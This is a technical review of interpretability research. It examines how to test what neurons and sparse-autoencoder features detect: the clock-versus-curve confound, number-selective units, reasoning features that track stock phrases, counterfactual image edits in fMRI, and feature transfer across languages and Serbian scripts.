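Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, had a language model propose a neuron's invariances and then generated images that varied along them. They used digital twins, networks trained to predict how individual neurons in a monkey's brain respond to images. The twins covered 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and had a language model describe the 15 most activating ones in detail. From the descriptions alone, the language model hypothesized which features an image must have to activate the neuron and which properties can vary, such as the object's identity, material or lighting. It then wrote 15 image prompts that kept the required features and varied the other properties. An image generator made an image from each prompt, and the researchers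 rotated, shifted and resized each image to find the version that the twin responded to most.

In both V4 and V1, 96.1% of neurons responded more strongly to a generated image than to 95% of photographs. Random photographs given the same adjustments reached that level for 8.8% of V4 neurons and 8.1% of V1 neurons, so the hypotheses contain information about what activates the neurons.

These results are much weaker evidence for the proposed invariances, because each neuron's score comes from its best image. A neuron that responded to one image but not the other 14 would count as a success. A test of invariance would measure what share of the 15 images keep the response high and how much the response varies among them.

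Using only the best image also makes passing easier. If the best of 15 random photographs were used in the same way, it would pass the 95th percentile for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even before any rotation. The baselines of 8–9% must therefore use a different count, so comparing them with the results for the descriptions overstates the descriptions' benefit. At the 99th percentile, the same calculation gives 14%, still far below the 84.4% of V4 neurons that passed.

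Lad and colleagues describe a V4 neuron that responds to round, glossy, eye-like shapes. The generated images included the shape but didn't fully reflect the neuron's invariance to background color. This may be partly because the instructions told the language model to keep strictly to the background color in the hypothesis. The proposals also come only from 15 top-activating photographs, so they can miss an invariance those photographs don't show. Every response is a digital twin's prediction, so the results still need testing in animals.

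### How the image generator limits the search

A search can find only images that its generator can produce. Wang and Ponce's level-set study and Stretch-and-Squeeze both used the same type of generator, which produces texture-like images that rarely look like photographs. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) measured how much the choice of generator matters. In 154 sessions, they used the same neuron's firing rate to steer two searches at once, one with a texture-like generator and one with BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. The table shows how often each search significantly raised the firing rate.

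| Brain area | Texture-like generator | Object-like generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher using only the object-like generator would have found no peak for any of the V1 neurons, and so no level set around one. In PIT, both generators worked about equally well but could lead to different pictures. For one recording site, the texture-like search ended with a brown curved surface and the object-like search with a birdlike creature on grass. The two images produced similar firing rates and contained a similar curved edge. Someone who had seen only the object-like search might have described the images that drive the site as variations on a bird.

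Tausani and colleagues chose the less realistic generator because a realistic one tends to add details that early and middle layers probably don't encode. With this generator, however, the Stretch-and-Squeeze results lacked the fine, high-frequency patterns that the most activating images for ordinary networks usually contain. The search therefore could not have detected any tolerance to changes in those patterns.

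### How the distance measure shapes the result

Whether an image has changed a lot depends on the distance measure. Adding 0.35 to every color value of a dark photograph moves it by about 136 in pixel distance, nearly as far as replacing it with another photograph of the same category. But most people would say that only the brightness had changed. This helps explain why stretching pixels mainly revealed tolerance for brightness and contrast.

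Dividing each distance by the distance between two photographs of the same category makes distances from different layers comparable. In the robust network, the stretched images were 2.0 times that distance away in pixels, 1.8 times in the middle layer and 1.7 times in the late layer. The ordinary network's figures were 2.0, 1.3 and 2.2. Although the two networks share the same architecture, they differ in which layer looks most tolerant.

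The choice of distance measure also affects the ratio of 1.77, so the ratio doesn't describe the unit alone. LPIPS relies on features inside a neural network, and these may resemble the features that late units respond to. If so, LPIPS would give the most weight to the changes that most affect those units, which would make the response appear to fall at about the same rate in every direction. A measure that gave more weight to color could make the same response appear to fall much more slowly in some directions than in others.

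### Invariances without names

Wang and Ponce report that most level sets, unlike the hue circle, contained changes with no easy label. They suggest that when a neuron is tuned to several features, more of one can make up for less of another. For example, if a neuron's activation were 3 × roundness + 2 × redness, an object with a roundness of 0.8 and a redness of 0.3 would give an activation of 3.0, and so would one with a roundness of 0.4 and a redness of 0.9. The neuron would be invariant to this exchange, which no ordinary word describes, but not to a change in either property alone. A neuron tuned to dozens of features would allow many more such exchanges.

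Methods that describe features in words can miss such changes. Lad and colleagues also described what suppresses each neuron. Images made from these descriptions pushed 97.6% of the neurons tested in V4 below the 5th percentile, compared with 56.6% in V1. One explanation they offer is that language is too coarse to specify properties such as precise orientation and stripe spacing.

Another approach is to generate images by varying properties that already have names. In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) shaped a three-dimensional object to activate a model V4 neuron, then turned the object and moved the light in measured steps. One neuron tolerated moderate rotation but responded strongly only when the light came from certain directions. Such results are easy to describe, but researchers have to choose the properties in advance, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with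 shifts and rotations.

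## Does the neuron respond to the feature or to something that occurs with it?

Attributes tend to occur together in natural images and texts. Clocks have round rims, a large group of dots covers more area than a small one, and written-out reasoning is full of phrases such as "let me check". A neuron that fires on one attribute will also fire on most examples of the other, so its activations on ordinary data may be consistent with either. Researchers test for this confound by finding or making inputs that contain each attribute without the other.

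### The four cases

For a neuron that might detect curves or clocks, there are four kinds of input:

| | Curve | No curve |
|---|---|---|
| **Clock** | Round clock face | Square clock face with straight marks |
| **No clock** | Drawn arc | Blank wall |

A curve detector fires on the round clock and the arc, while a clock detector fires on both clocks. A neuron that needs both attributes fires only on the round clock, and a neuron that needs either one fires on everything except the wall. All four neurons fire on the round clock and not on the wall, so testing them only on round clocks and blank walls cannot distinguish them, however many images are used.

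Real neurons rarely give such clean results, so it helps to calculate how much each attribute adds. Suppose the activations are 100 for the round clock, 90 for the arc, 10 for the square clock and 0 for the wall. The average effect of adding each attribute is then

effect of the curve = ½ × [(100 − 10) + (90 − 0)] = 90

effect of the clock = ½ × [(100 − 90) + (10 − 0)] = 10

Here the curve adds 90 whether or not there is a clock. If it added much more with a clock than without one, the two attributes would interact, and the averages would be misleading.

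Such a test can rule out only the confounds that its designers thought of. For example, the drawn arc removes the clock but keeps a sharp edge between light and dark, so ruling out edges requires another set of images.

### Clocks and the curve neuron

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate curve neuron 3b:379 show clocks. The neuron's activation is a single number for a whole patch of the image, so it doesn't show whether the rim, the hands or the numerals made the neuron fire. Researchers studying curve neurons used attribution to find out.

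Attribution splits the neuron's pre-activation into a constant, b, and the contributions of neurons in the previous layer, 3a:

z = b + Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

Each term wᵢ × hᵢ is the contribution of one 3a neuron at one position. With invented numbers, a small-curve neuron with an activation of 40 and a weight of 3 contributes 40 × 3 = 120, a line neuron contributes 30 × 2 = 60, and a neuron for the opposite curve contributes 10 × (−4) = −40. If the constant is −50, the pre-activation is 90, and the small-curve neuron supplies 120 of the 180 in positive contributions.

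To make thousands of such contributions readable, the researchers used feature visualization to produce an image that activates the contributing 3a neurons together. They ignored the signs of the contributions, so the image also showed what had inhibited 3b:379. From these images, they concluded that the curves in the photographs activated 3b:379, rather than something spuriously correlated with curves.

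Attribution is exact for this one step, because setting a 3a neuron to zero would change the pre-activation by exactly that neuron's contribution. But it doesn't show what in the photograph activated the 3a neurons, some of which are curve detectors themselves. Even a perfect attribution to the rim of a clock wouldn't show whether the neuron under study responds to curves or to clocks, because the rim is both a curve and part of a clock.

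The better evidence for the causal claim comes from images without clocks. The neuron responds very strongly to plain drawn arcs, so it doesn't need a clock. Feature visualization also kept producing curves when the researchers optimized for different kinds of images, which makes an equally strong response to clock faces themselves unlikely. None of the experiments tested a clock without a curve. The closest test used drawn angles, but it checked for a different confound, edges at the right orientation.

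### Units that respond to number

The number of objects in a picture is harder to isolate than a curve, because it can't change without something else changing too. Adding dots of the same size increases the total area they cover, and keeping that area constant means shrinking the dots.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for number-selective units in a network that had learned only to classify photographs of objects. They showed it images with 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots, in three sets:

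| Image set | Roughly constant across numbers | Still changes with number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Size of each dot | Total area of the dots |
| First control | Total area and average distance between dots | Size of each dot |
| Second control | Outline around the whole group, above four items | How tightly the items are packed |

In the standard set, each dot has a radius of about 7 pixels, so one dot covers about 150 pixels and 30 dots cover about 4,600. The first control fixes the total dot area at 1,200 pixels, so a single dot has a radius of about 20 pixels and each of 30 dots has a radius of less than 4. The second control also mixes circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles.

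No image set removes every confound, so the test compares responses across sets. A unit that responds to total area will respond more to 30 dots than to one in the standard set but about equally to both in the first control. Nasr and colleagues checked for such differences with a two-way analysis of variance, which tests for effects of number, image set and the interaction between them. They called a unit number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the set nor the interaction did.

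The test used seven images for each of the 48 combinations of number and set, 336 in all, and 3,601 of the 37,632 units in the final layer (9.6%) passed. Each of these units responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers further from it, as number-selective neurons recorded in monkeys do. The tuning curves were wider for units that preferred larger numbers, but their width was nearly constant on a logarithmic scale. A small network given only these units' activations learned to judge whether two new images had the same number of dots, with 81% accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

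Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more images. At 20 images per combination, only about 2% of units passed, and at 80 none did. They concluded that Nasr and colleagues had been misled by a sample far too small for the number of units tested.

However, chance can't account for most of the original 3,601 units. If none of the 37,632 units responded to number, about 376 (1%) would still pass the first requirement. Using more images wouldn't lower that rate, because the threshold stays at 1%. The units that dropped out more likely failed the other requirements, because with 80 images per combination the analysis can detect small differences between the image sets that it misses with seven.

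The original criterion therefore counted a failure to find a difference as evidence of invariance, and the larger test disqualified units for differences that may have been tiny. Neither shows how closely a typical unit follows number. To find out, researchers would need to choose in advance the largest difference between sets they would tolerate, then check whether the measured difference is reliably smaller.

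Zhang and Wu showed that units can pass the larger test by training a network of the same design to report the number of dots. In its final layer, 68.4% of units were number-selective, and about 60% still passed at 100 images per combination. This makes it less likely that they found zero earlier only because the test was impossible to pass. But they trained this network on images from the same three sets, which rewarded it for ignoring the differences between them. When they made the sizes of the objects vary 50% more, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, and it remained accurate only for numbers up to four.

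Zhang and Wu also ran the original small test on an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8% of units passed, more than in the trained network. They treat this as a sign that the test is flawed. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* instead takes reports of number-tuned units in untrained networks as support for the original idea that a sense of number arises from the basic workings of the visual system. The control shows that a network can have units that pass without learning object recognition, but not whether the units in either network respond to the number of dots or to something that changes with it.

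A neuron that seems to respond to the number of dots in an image may instead respond to aggregate Fourier power, a measure of the image's total contrast across different spatial scales. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* reports that this measure follows number closely across a wide range of dot displays. Fourier power also predicted responses from earlier neural network studies better than number did when those responses rose or fell steadily as dots were added. In higher areas of the human brain, responses that peak at a particular number followed number more closely than they followed Fourier power.

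Most of the units Nasr and colleagues found peak inside the tested range, so this confound doesn't obviously explain them. But 1,110 units peak at 1 and another 133 at 30, about a third of the total, and a peak at either end of the range is hard to distinguish from a steady fall or rise. The controls equalized area, density and outline but not contrast, and the original analysis couldn't have revealed that by itself.

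### Reasoning features in language models

Text that works through a problem differs from other text in vocabulary as well as logic. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) tested whether SAE features that seem to detect reasoning respond only to the vocabulary.

They began with a common way of finding such features. They took reasoning text from a set of worked mathematics problems and a set of answers to general questions, and non-reasoning text from a large general corpus. They cut the texts to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. Then they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

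d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

For each of 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features with the highest d. This comparison sets reasoning that has its usual phrases against text that mostly has neither, so a feature for the word "wait" could do very well. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to meet three criteria:

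- It activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't activate on non-reasoning text just because the text contains phrases common in reasoning.
- Its activation stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

Ma and colleagues tested the second criterion by token injection. For each feature, they found the tokens and short sequences with the highest average activations in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into 500 non-reasoning texts. They tried eight strategies, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or inserting tokens with the words that usually come before them. They recalculated d between the altered and unaltered texts and classed each feature by its largest d from any strategy.

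The last column of the table converts each threshold into the probability that a random altered text activates the feature more than a random unaltered one, assuming that activations in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Class | Shift in activation | Share of candidates across the 14 combinations | Chance that the altered text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 23–66% | At least 71% |
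| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 64–71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 56–64% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | Below 56% |

The paper's headline result is that inserting a few tokens activates 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, when the first three classes are added together. "Activates" overstates the effect in the weak class, where an altered text produces a higher activation than an unaltered one only slightly more than half the time. If we count only medium and large shifts, the range is 29% to 75%. In two older Gemma 2 models, the total was as low as 43%, and no more than 8% of candidates showed a large shift.

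Using the best of eight strategies raises the risk of false positives, but chance can't explain these numbers. With 500 texts in each condition, random variation would push d above 0.2 less than once in a thousand comparisons, so eight attempts would misclassify fewer than one feature in a hundred. The rule has a larger effect on what the label means, because a feature counts as token-driven even if it responds to the tokens under only one of the eight strategies. The unaltered texts also had nothing inserted, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of disrupting the text with any unexpected words.

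A feature can respond to the tokens and still respond more to reasoning. In one combination, with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the average activation was 416.5 on unaltered text, 549.8 after token injection and 558.3 on reasoning text. Injection closed 94% of the gap between unaltered and reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so injection closed 36% of the gap between medians. A few features with very large activations can dominate the average, and the typical feature may have responded to something in the reasoning text that the inserted tokens didn't supply.

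### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on 248 of the context-dependent features. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, a feature's top tokens and some texts that strongly activated it, and asked the model to hypothesize what the feature detects. In each round, the model then wrote five non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature and five paraphrases of reasoning texts meant not to activate it.

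A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it produced more than half the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three successes of each kind or ten rounds, and the language model then classified the feature from this evidence. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features and 236 as confounds with high confidence. A further 117 features from three other models gave the same result.

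Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature activated strongly on "First, I need to" in a passage where the writer only needed to catch their breath after running from the subway. Another feature barely activated on a paraphrase that still worked out 100 − 27 by borrowing from the next column.

Other examples depend on a narrow idea of reasoning. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, someone looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, which is a small piece of practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to preserve. One original text contained a plan for answering a question about recent advances in AI, but its paraphrase only said that generative AI is advancing quickly. A feature that tracked the planning should stop firing on the paraphrase.

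### Why sparsity might favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why an SAE might learn the vocabulary of reasoning and miss the reasoning itself. They assume that a reasoning text's activation vector has two parts. One represents a cue, such as the word "wait", and always points in the same direction. The other varies from text to text and spreads evenly over many directions.

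An SAE that penalizes activity reduces each component by a fixed amount and sets any component smaller than that amount to zero. It therefore keeps most of the cue, which is one large component, and removes nearly all of the rest, which consists of many small ones.

Suppose the cue and the varying part each have a size of 1, and the penalty removes 0.2 from each component. The cue has one component, so it shrinks to 0.8. If the varying part spreads over 4 directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and about half of that part's energy (the sum of its squared components) survives. If it spreads over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, and only 1.2% of the energy survives. The theorem shows that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and a related result covers SAEs that keep only a fixed number of components.

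The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning has no direction of its own that stays the same across texts. If reasoning had such a direction, the same calculation would preserve it as it preserves the cue. The theorem describes what would happen if reasoning were spread out, but gives no evidence that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simplified and use it only to motivate their experiments.

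### Could any feature have passed?

A result of zero out of 248 is informative only if a genuine reasoning feature would have passed the test. Researchers usually check this with a positive control, a case already known to have the property being tested for. Ma and colleagues describe no such control. They could have run the same procedure on a classifier trained to detect reasoning across many styles of writing. If the classifier had also failed, the test would have been too strict to distinguish a good detector of reasoning from a detector of stock phrases.

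The search could reject a fairly good detector. Suppose only 10% of the texts written to fool a feature succeed. The language model writes 50 potential false positives over ten rounds, and the chance that at least three succeed is 89%. The same is true of the potential false negatives. A feature that responded correctly to 90% of the texts designed to fool it would therefore usually fail.

Most searches didn't need ten rounds, though. Ma and colleagues report search lengths for 153 features, and 75% of the searches finished within two rounds. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance of finding at least three false positives in ten attempts would be 7%. For most of these features, the success rate must have been considerably higher than 10%, so repeated searching doesn't explain the overall result, although it may explain the slower cases.

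In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 candidates from the mathematics dataset were also among the top 100 from the general questions. This comparison doesn't rely on the language model's judgments or the strict definition. A feature for general reasoning should rank highly in both datasets, so most candidates probably depend on the subject or style of one of them. Translating the texts would test this further, because it removes more of the shared vocabulary than paraphrasing does.

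The experiments provide good evidence that comparing reasoning text with other text is a poor way to identify reasoning features, but much weaker evidence about whether an SAE contains any. The selection method favors features tied to vocabulary, and the definition of a reasoning feature excludes any feature that responds to both the phrases and the logic of reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that such mixed features may exist and that a model may spread reasoning over many features.

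### Removing the concept from an image

Brain researchers have the same problem when they name a region after the images that activate it. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, introduced a method called BrainTRACE that builds the missing comparisons automatically. For each concept, it uses three sets of images:

- Positive images show the concept, such as a person surfing.
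- Semantic negatives show related things without it, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing.
- Counterfactual edits start from a positive image and remove or replace the concept while changing as little else as possible.

The edits control for the background, colors and position of objects, even if nobody has listed them as possible confounds. For the concept "text", an editing model replaced the writing on a sign with shapes and left the sign and its surroundings in place. A vision-language model then checked that the concept was gone.

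A model uses the images to predict a person's brain activity in about 40,000 voxels, the small volumes of tissue that an fMRI scanner measures. BrainTRACE compares each voxel's average response to the positive images with its response to the ten semantic negatives that activate it most. It also compares the voxel's response to each positive image with its response to whichever edit of that image activates it most. The average of these two differences is the voxel's specificity score, which differs from the specificity defined earlier as a probability.

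Golbari and colleagues tested 260 concepts on one person's data. When they chose regions by predicted activation alone, 73.4% had a negative specificity score. For example, the region that an earlier method had linked to surfing responded about as strongly to the negatives, so water, people or body posture may have caused the response.

A confound doesn't necessarily explain all of the 73.4%, because the comparison is demanding. If a voxel's responses to 90 negatives follow a normal distribution, the top ten average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A voxel that responds to the concept one standard deviation more strongly, on average, than to the negatives would still get a negative score on this part of the test.

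Choosing regions by specificity reduced the failures to 23% of concepts, while 38.7% passed. The method named no region for the remaining 38.3%. Among the regions it named, about 37% still failed on new images. Golbari and colleagues traced many failures to semantic negatives that had not fully excluded the concept, particularly for broad concepts such as "sky" and "reflection".

Unlike the study of reasoning features, the BrainTRACE study includes a positive control. Earlier research had located brain regions that respond to bodies, faces, places and words. Among the 100 voxels that BrainTRACE ranked highest for each category, the share inside the known region was 99% for bodies, 90% for faces, 74% for places and 99% for words. The strict comparison can therefore identify at least some broad, well-established categories.

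The weakest part of the method is its prediction of brain activity. Golbari and colleagues confirmed some results with brain scans of people looking at positive images and semantic negatives, but the scores for edited images are based only on predictions. If the prediction model learned to associate surfers with waves, it may predict the wrong response when an edit separates them.

An artificial network doesn't have this problem, because researchers can run the edited image through it and read the activation directly. For the curve neuron, they could replace the round rim of a clock in a photo with a square one and leave the rest of the photo unchanged.

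## Does a feature survive a change of language, script or medium?

A photograph of a clock and the word "clock" have no shapes, colors or letters in common, so a feature that fires on both is unlikely to depend on how a clock looks or how the word is spelled. Changing the language, script or medium of an input removes many confounds at once. But if the feature stops firing, researchers can't tell which change was responsible unless they vary each one separately.

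### Photographs, drawings and written names

In 2005, neuroscientists reported that some neurons in the human brain respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and even images of the written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. They compared three neurons:

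| Neuron | Photographs | Drawings | Images of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neuron | Halle Berry, including in costume | Sketches of her | "Halle Berry" |
| CLIP neuron 244 | Spider-Man, and real spiders | Spider-Man comics and spider icons | "spider" and other words |
| InceptionV1 neuron 483 | Faces | No significant response | No significant response |

The last column uses pictures of words, which the vision half of CLIP had to read. Neuron 244 responds across all three media, but it also responds to real spiders, so "Spider-Man" is too narrow a name for it.

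The comparison shows which kinds of input can activate a neuron but not how many relevant inputs fail to activate it. The team's closest study of a single neuron has the same limitation, because it measured specificity rather than sensitivity. They labelled about 650 images from different activation levels by hand and found that more than 90% of those that activated the neuron by over 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump.

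Some of CLIP's neurons also responded to the same meaning in different languages. One responded to images of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although the training data had been filtered to be English. However, Goh and colleagues found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. They couldn't tell whether the difference arose because the filter let through more text in other Latin-script languages or because a new language is easier to learn when the alphabet is already familiar.

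### Text features that fire on images

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the three others they examined closely also fired on relevant images. They showed examples but did not measure how often this happens.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) measured how often text-trained SAE features matched the content of an image. They trained a single linear map to connect a vision model to Gemma 2 2B, leaving both models unchanged, and applied the SAEs to the positions in Gemma that held pieces of the image. At each layer, they removed features that fire on a large share of inputs, took the three most active of the rest, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the image. The match rate rose steeply in the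 middle of the network and settled around layer 18 of 26.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reproduced that pattern in Gemma but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the match rate stayed low at every layer. When they trained the linear map with an extra penalty for vectors that the text SAE could not rebuild, the match rate roughly tripled in Gemma 2 2B and reached a similar level in Llama. Whether a text feature fires on a picture therefore depends partly on how the picture is mapped into the model.

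In both studies, an image counted as a match if any of three descriptions fit it, so a "cat" feature could miss most photographs of cats without lowering the score if a feature for "animals" or "pets" fired instead. A text-trained SAE may also lack features for things that text rarely describes. *Line of Sight* (2025) avoids this limitation by training SAEs on captioned images, with a balance of text and image tokens.

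### One language in two scripts

Translating a sentence changes its words and their order, often its script, and sometimes its exact meaning. If a feature fires on an English sentence but not on its Hindi translation, any of these changes could be the reason. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. The name Kennedy, for instance, is "Kenedi" in Latin letters and "Кенеди" in Cyrillic. The conversion changes the characters and tokens but keeps the words and their order, so the meaning stays the same.

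Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, built a test around this property using 300 professionally translated sentences from news, instructional and travel writing. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin script. Each of these variants has three conditions: the original, a paraphrase, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. This makes 3,600 texts in total. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them.

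Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired at the last token. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the sets of features, A and B, that fire on two texts:

J(A, B) = number of features in both sets / number of features in either set

In one middle layer, about 22 features fired on each text on average. If two texts activate 22 features each and share 12, 32 different features fire on at least one of them, so the overlap is 12/32, or about 0.38. Identical sets have an overlap of 1. The last column below converts each average overlap into a number of shared features, assuming 22 per text.

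| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language (and wording) | Serbian in Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

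The last two rows give the most informative comparison. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase share little except their meaning, yet their overlap is three times that of unrelated sentences, peaking at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Changing only the script has less effect than rewording a sentence. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study of 30 sentences, found the same. In that study, the overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion.

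A feature can survive translation without representing the topic. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that fired most consistently across six languages just before a model gave its answer. Many fired on the punctuation between the reasoning and the answer, or on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German. Karne's baseline controls for such features because unrelated sentences also end in punctuation, so any feature for the end of a sentence would raise both the 0.13 baseline and the 0.39.

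### Features that miss the same sentence

Overlap describes whole sets of features, so Karne then tested features individually. Karne paired a feature with a sentence if the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if the feature's label described content rather than a script, a format or a particular language. The labels were written automatically and came from the public directory Neuronpedia. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which the feature didn't fire on another version of the same sentence.

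| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average | Cyrillic misses / Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% | 1.35 |

On unrelated sentences, the same features failed to fire 77% to 96% of the time, so their firing depends on content. But in the deepest layer tested, they failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on an English paraphrase. One feature labeled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Some features fired on the Cyrillic version but not the Latin one.

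At layer 53, the features fired on 74% of the Latin sentences and 65% of the Cyrillic ones, a fall of about an eighth. The difference looks larger when misses are compared, because the features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.23 to 1.48, so the gap is too consistent to be chance. At layer 16, there is no detectable gap.

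An overlap well above the baseline is compatible with frequent misses. An overlap of 0.39 means that about 12 of the 22 features active on an English sentence are also active on its Russian paraphrase, while the other ten, or 45%, are not. The miss rates in the table are lower than 45% because Karne kept only features that had already fired in two languages. The two measures are also consistent in the later layers, where the overlap in meaning declines and the Serbian miss rate rises.

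### How the design affects the miss rates

Selecting features that fire on English and Russian makes the Serbian miss rate higher than an unbiased test would find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 features fire in all three languages, 20 fire only in English and Russian, and 20 fire only in Serbian and Russian. Selecting on English and Russian gives 80 features, which miss English 0% of the time and Serbian 25% of the time. Selecting on Serbian and Russian would reverse the two rates, even though equally many features fire in English and Serbian. Karne therefore treats the Serbian miss rates as upper bounds. Repeating the test with features selected on Serbian would show how much of the fourfold difference remains.

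The comparison between scripts is much safer, because the selection used neither form of Serbian. It also included one language in each script, English in Latin and Russian in Cyrillic.

Reading only the last token can also miss features that fired earlier in the sentence. A feature for musical instruments might fire on the word "violin" but be inactive by the final full stop, which would count as a miss even though the feature had detected the instrument. Serbian word order may also put a different word near the end. Karne tried averaging over all tokens or taking each feature's maximum, but neither method separated related from unrelated sentences as cleanly as reading the last token. Those checks measured the overlap between sets, so they don't show how many individual misses would disappear if the whole sentence counted.

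The miss rate also doesn't distinguish a slight drop in activation from a complete failure, because each result is recorded only as a hit or a miss. These SAEs use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that outputs zero unless the pre-activation exceeds a threshold learned for each feature. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold. A feature at that level could lose up to 40% of its activation and still count as a hit, while one just above its threshold would become a miss after losing a few percent.

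Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much activations weaken. They took short English phrases that activated Gemma 2 2B's features to more than 80% of their maximum and machine-translated them into nine languages. Average activations for Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi were 26% lower than for better-resourced languages at layer 6 and 20% lower at layer 25. If every feature in Karne's test weakened by 26%, those with activations below about 1.36 times their threshold would stop firing and the rest would show no change.

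In that study the gap shrank with depth, whereas in Karne's it grew. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Sin and colleagues used a smaller model, fragments only a few words long and translations of uneven quality. A poor translation can lower an activation by losing the concept, and they acknowledge that such errors are more likely in the less-resourced languages. Karne's Serbian sentences came from professional translators.

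Incomplete labels also make the misses harder to interpret. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels described the feature's top-activating inputs at least partly, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions because of something its label didn't mention. For example, a feature labelled "policy and government" fired on a sentence about spending money on flood-proof houses and water management. Those misses still show that the response didn't survive the change to Serbian, but they aren't failures to detect the labelled concept. Karne did the check alone, and only on misses, so it can't be used to calculate the features' sensitivity to the concepts in their labels.

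### Does training frequency explain the gap?

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that the model saw most often in training. In recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public web archive, about 40–45% of pages are in English, 6–7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. A 2016 estimate puts about 70% of Serbian usage in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic. The average miss rate rises as these shares fall, from 10.1% for English to 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian in Latin script and 26.1% for Serbian in Cyrillic.

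An ordering of four items is weak evidence, especially when the two most common languages are also the two used to select the features. The script comparison avoids that bias but relies on an uncertain estimate of how often each script appears in training. Karne's earlier study described the two scripts as about equally common in everyday use, and neither study had access to the mix of Gemma's training data.

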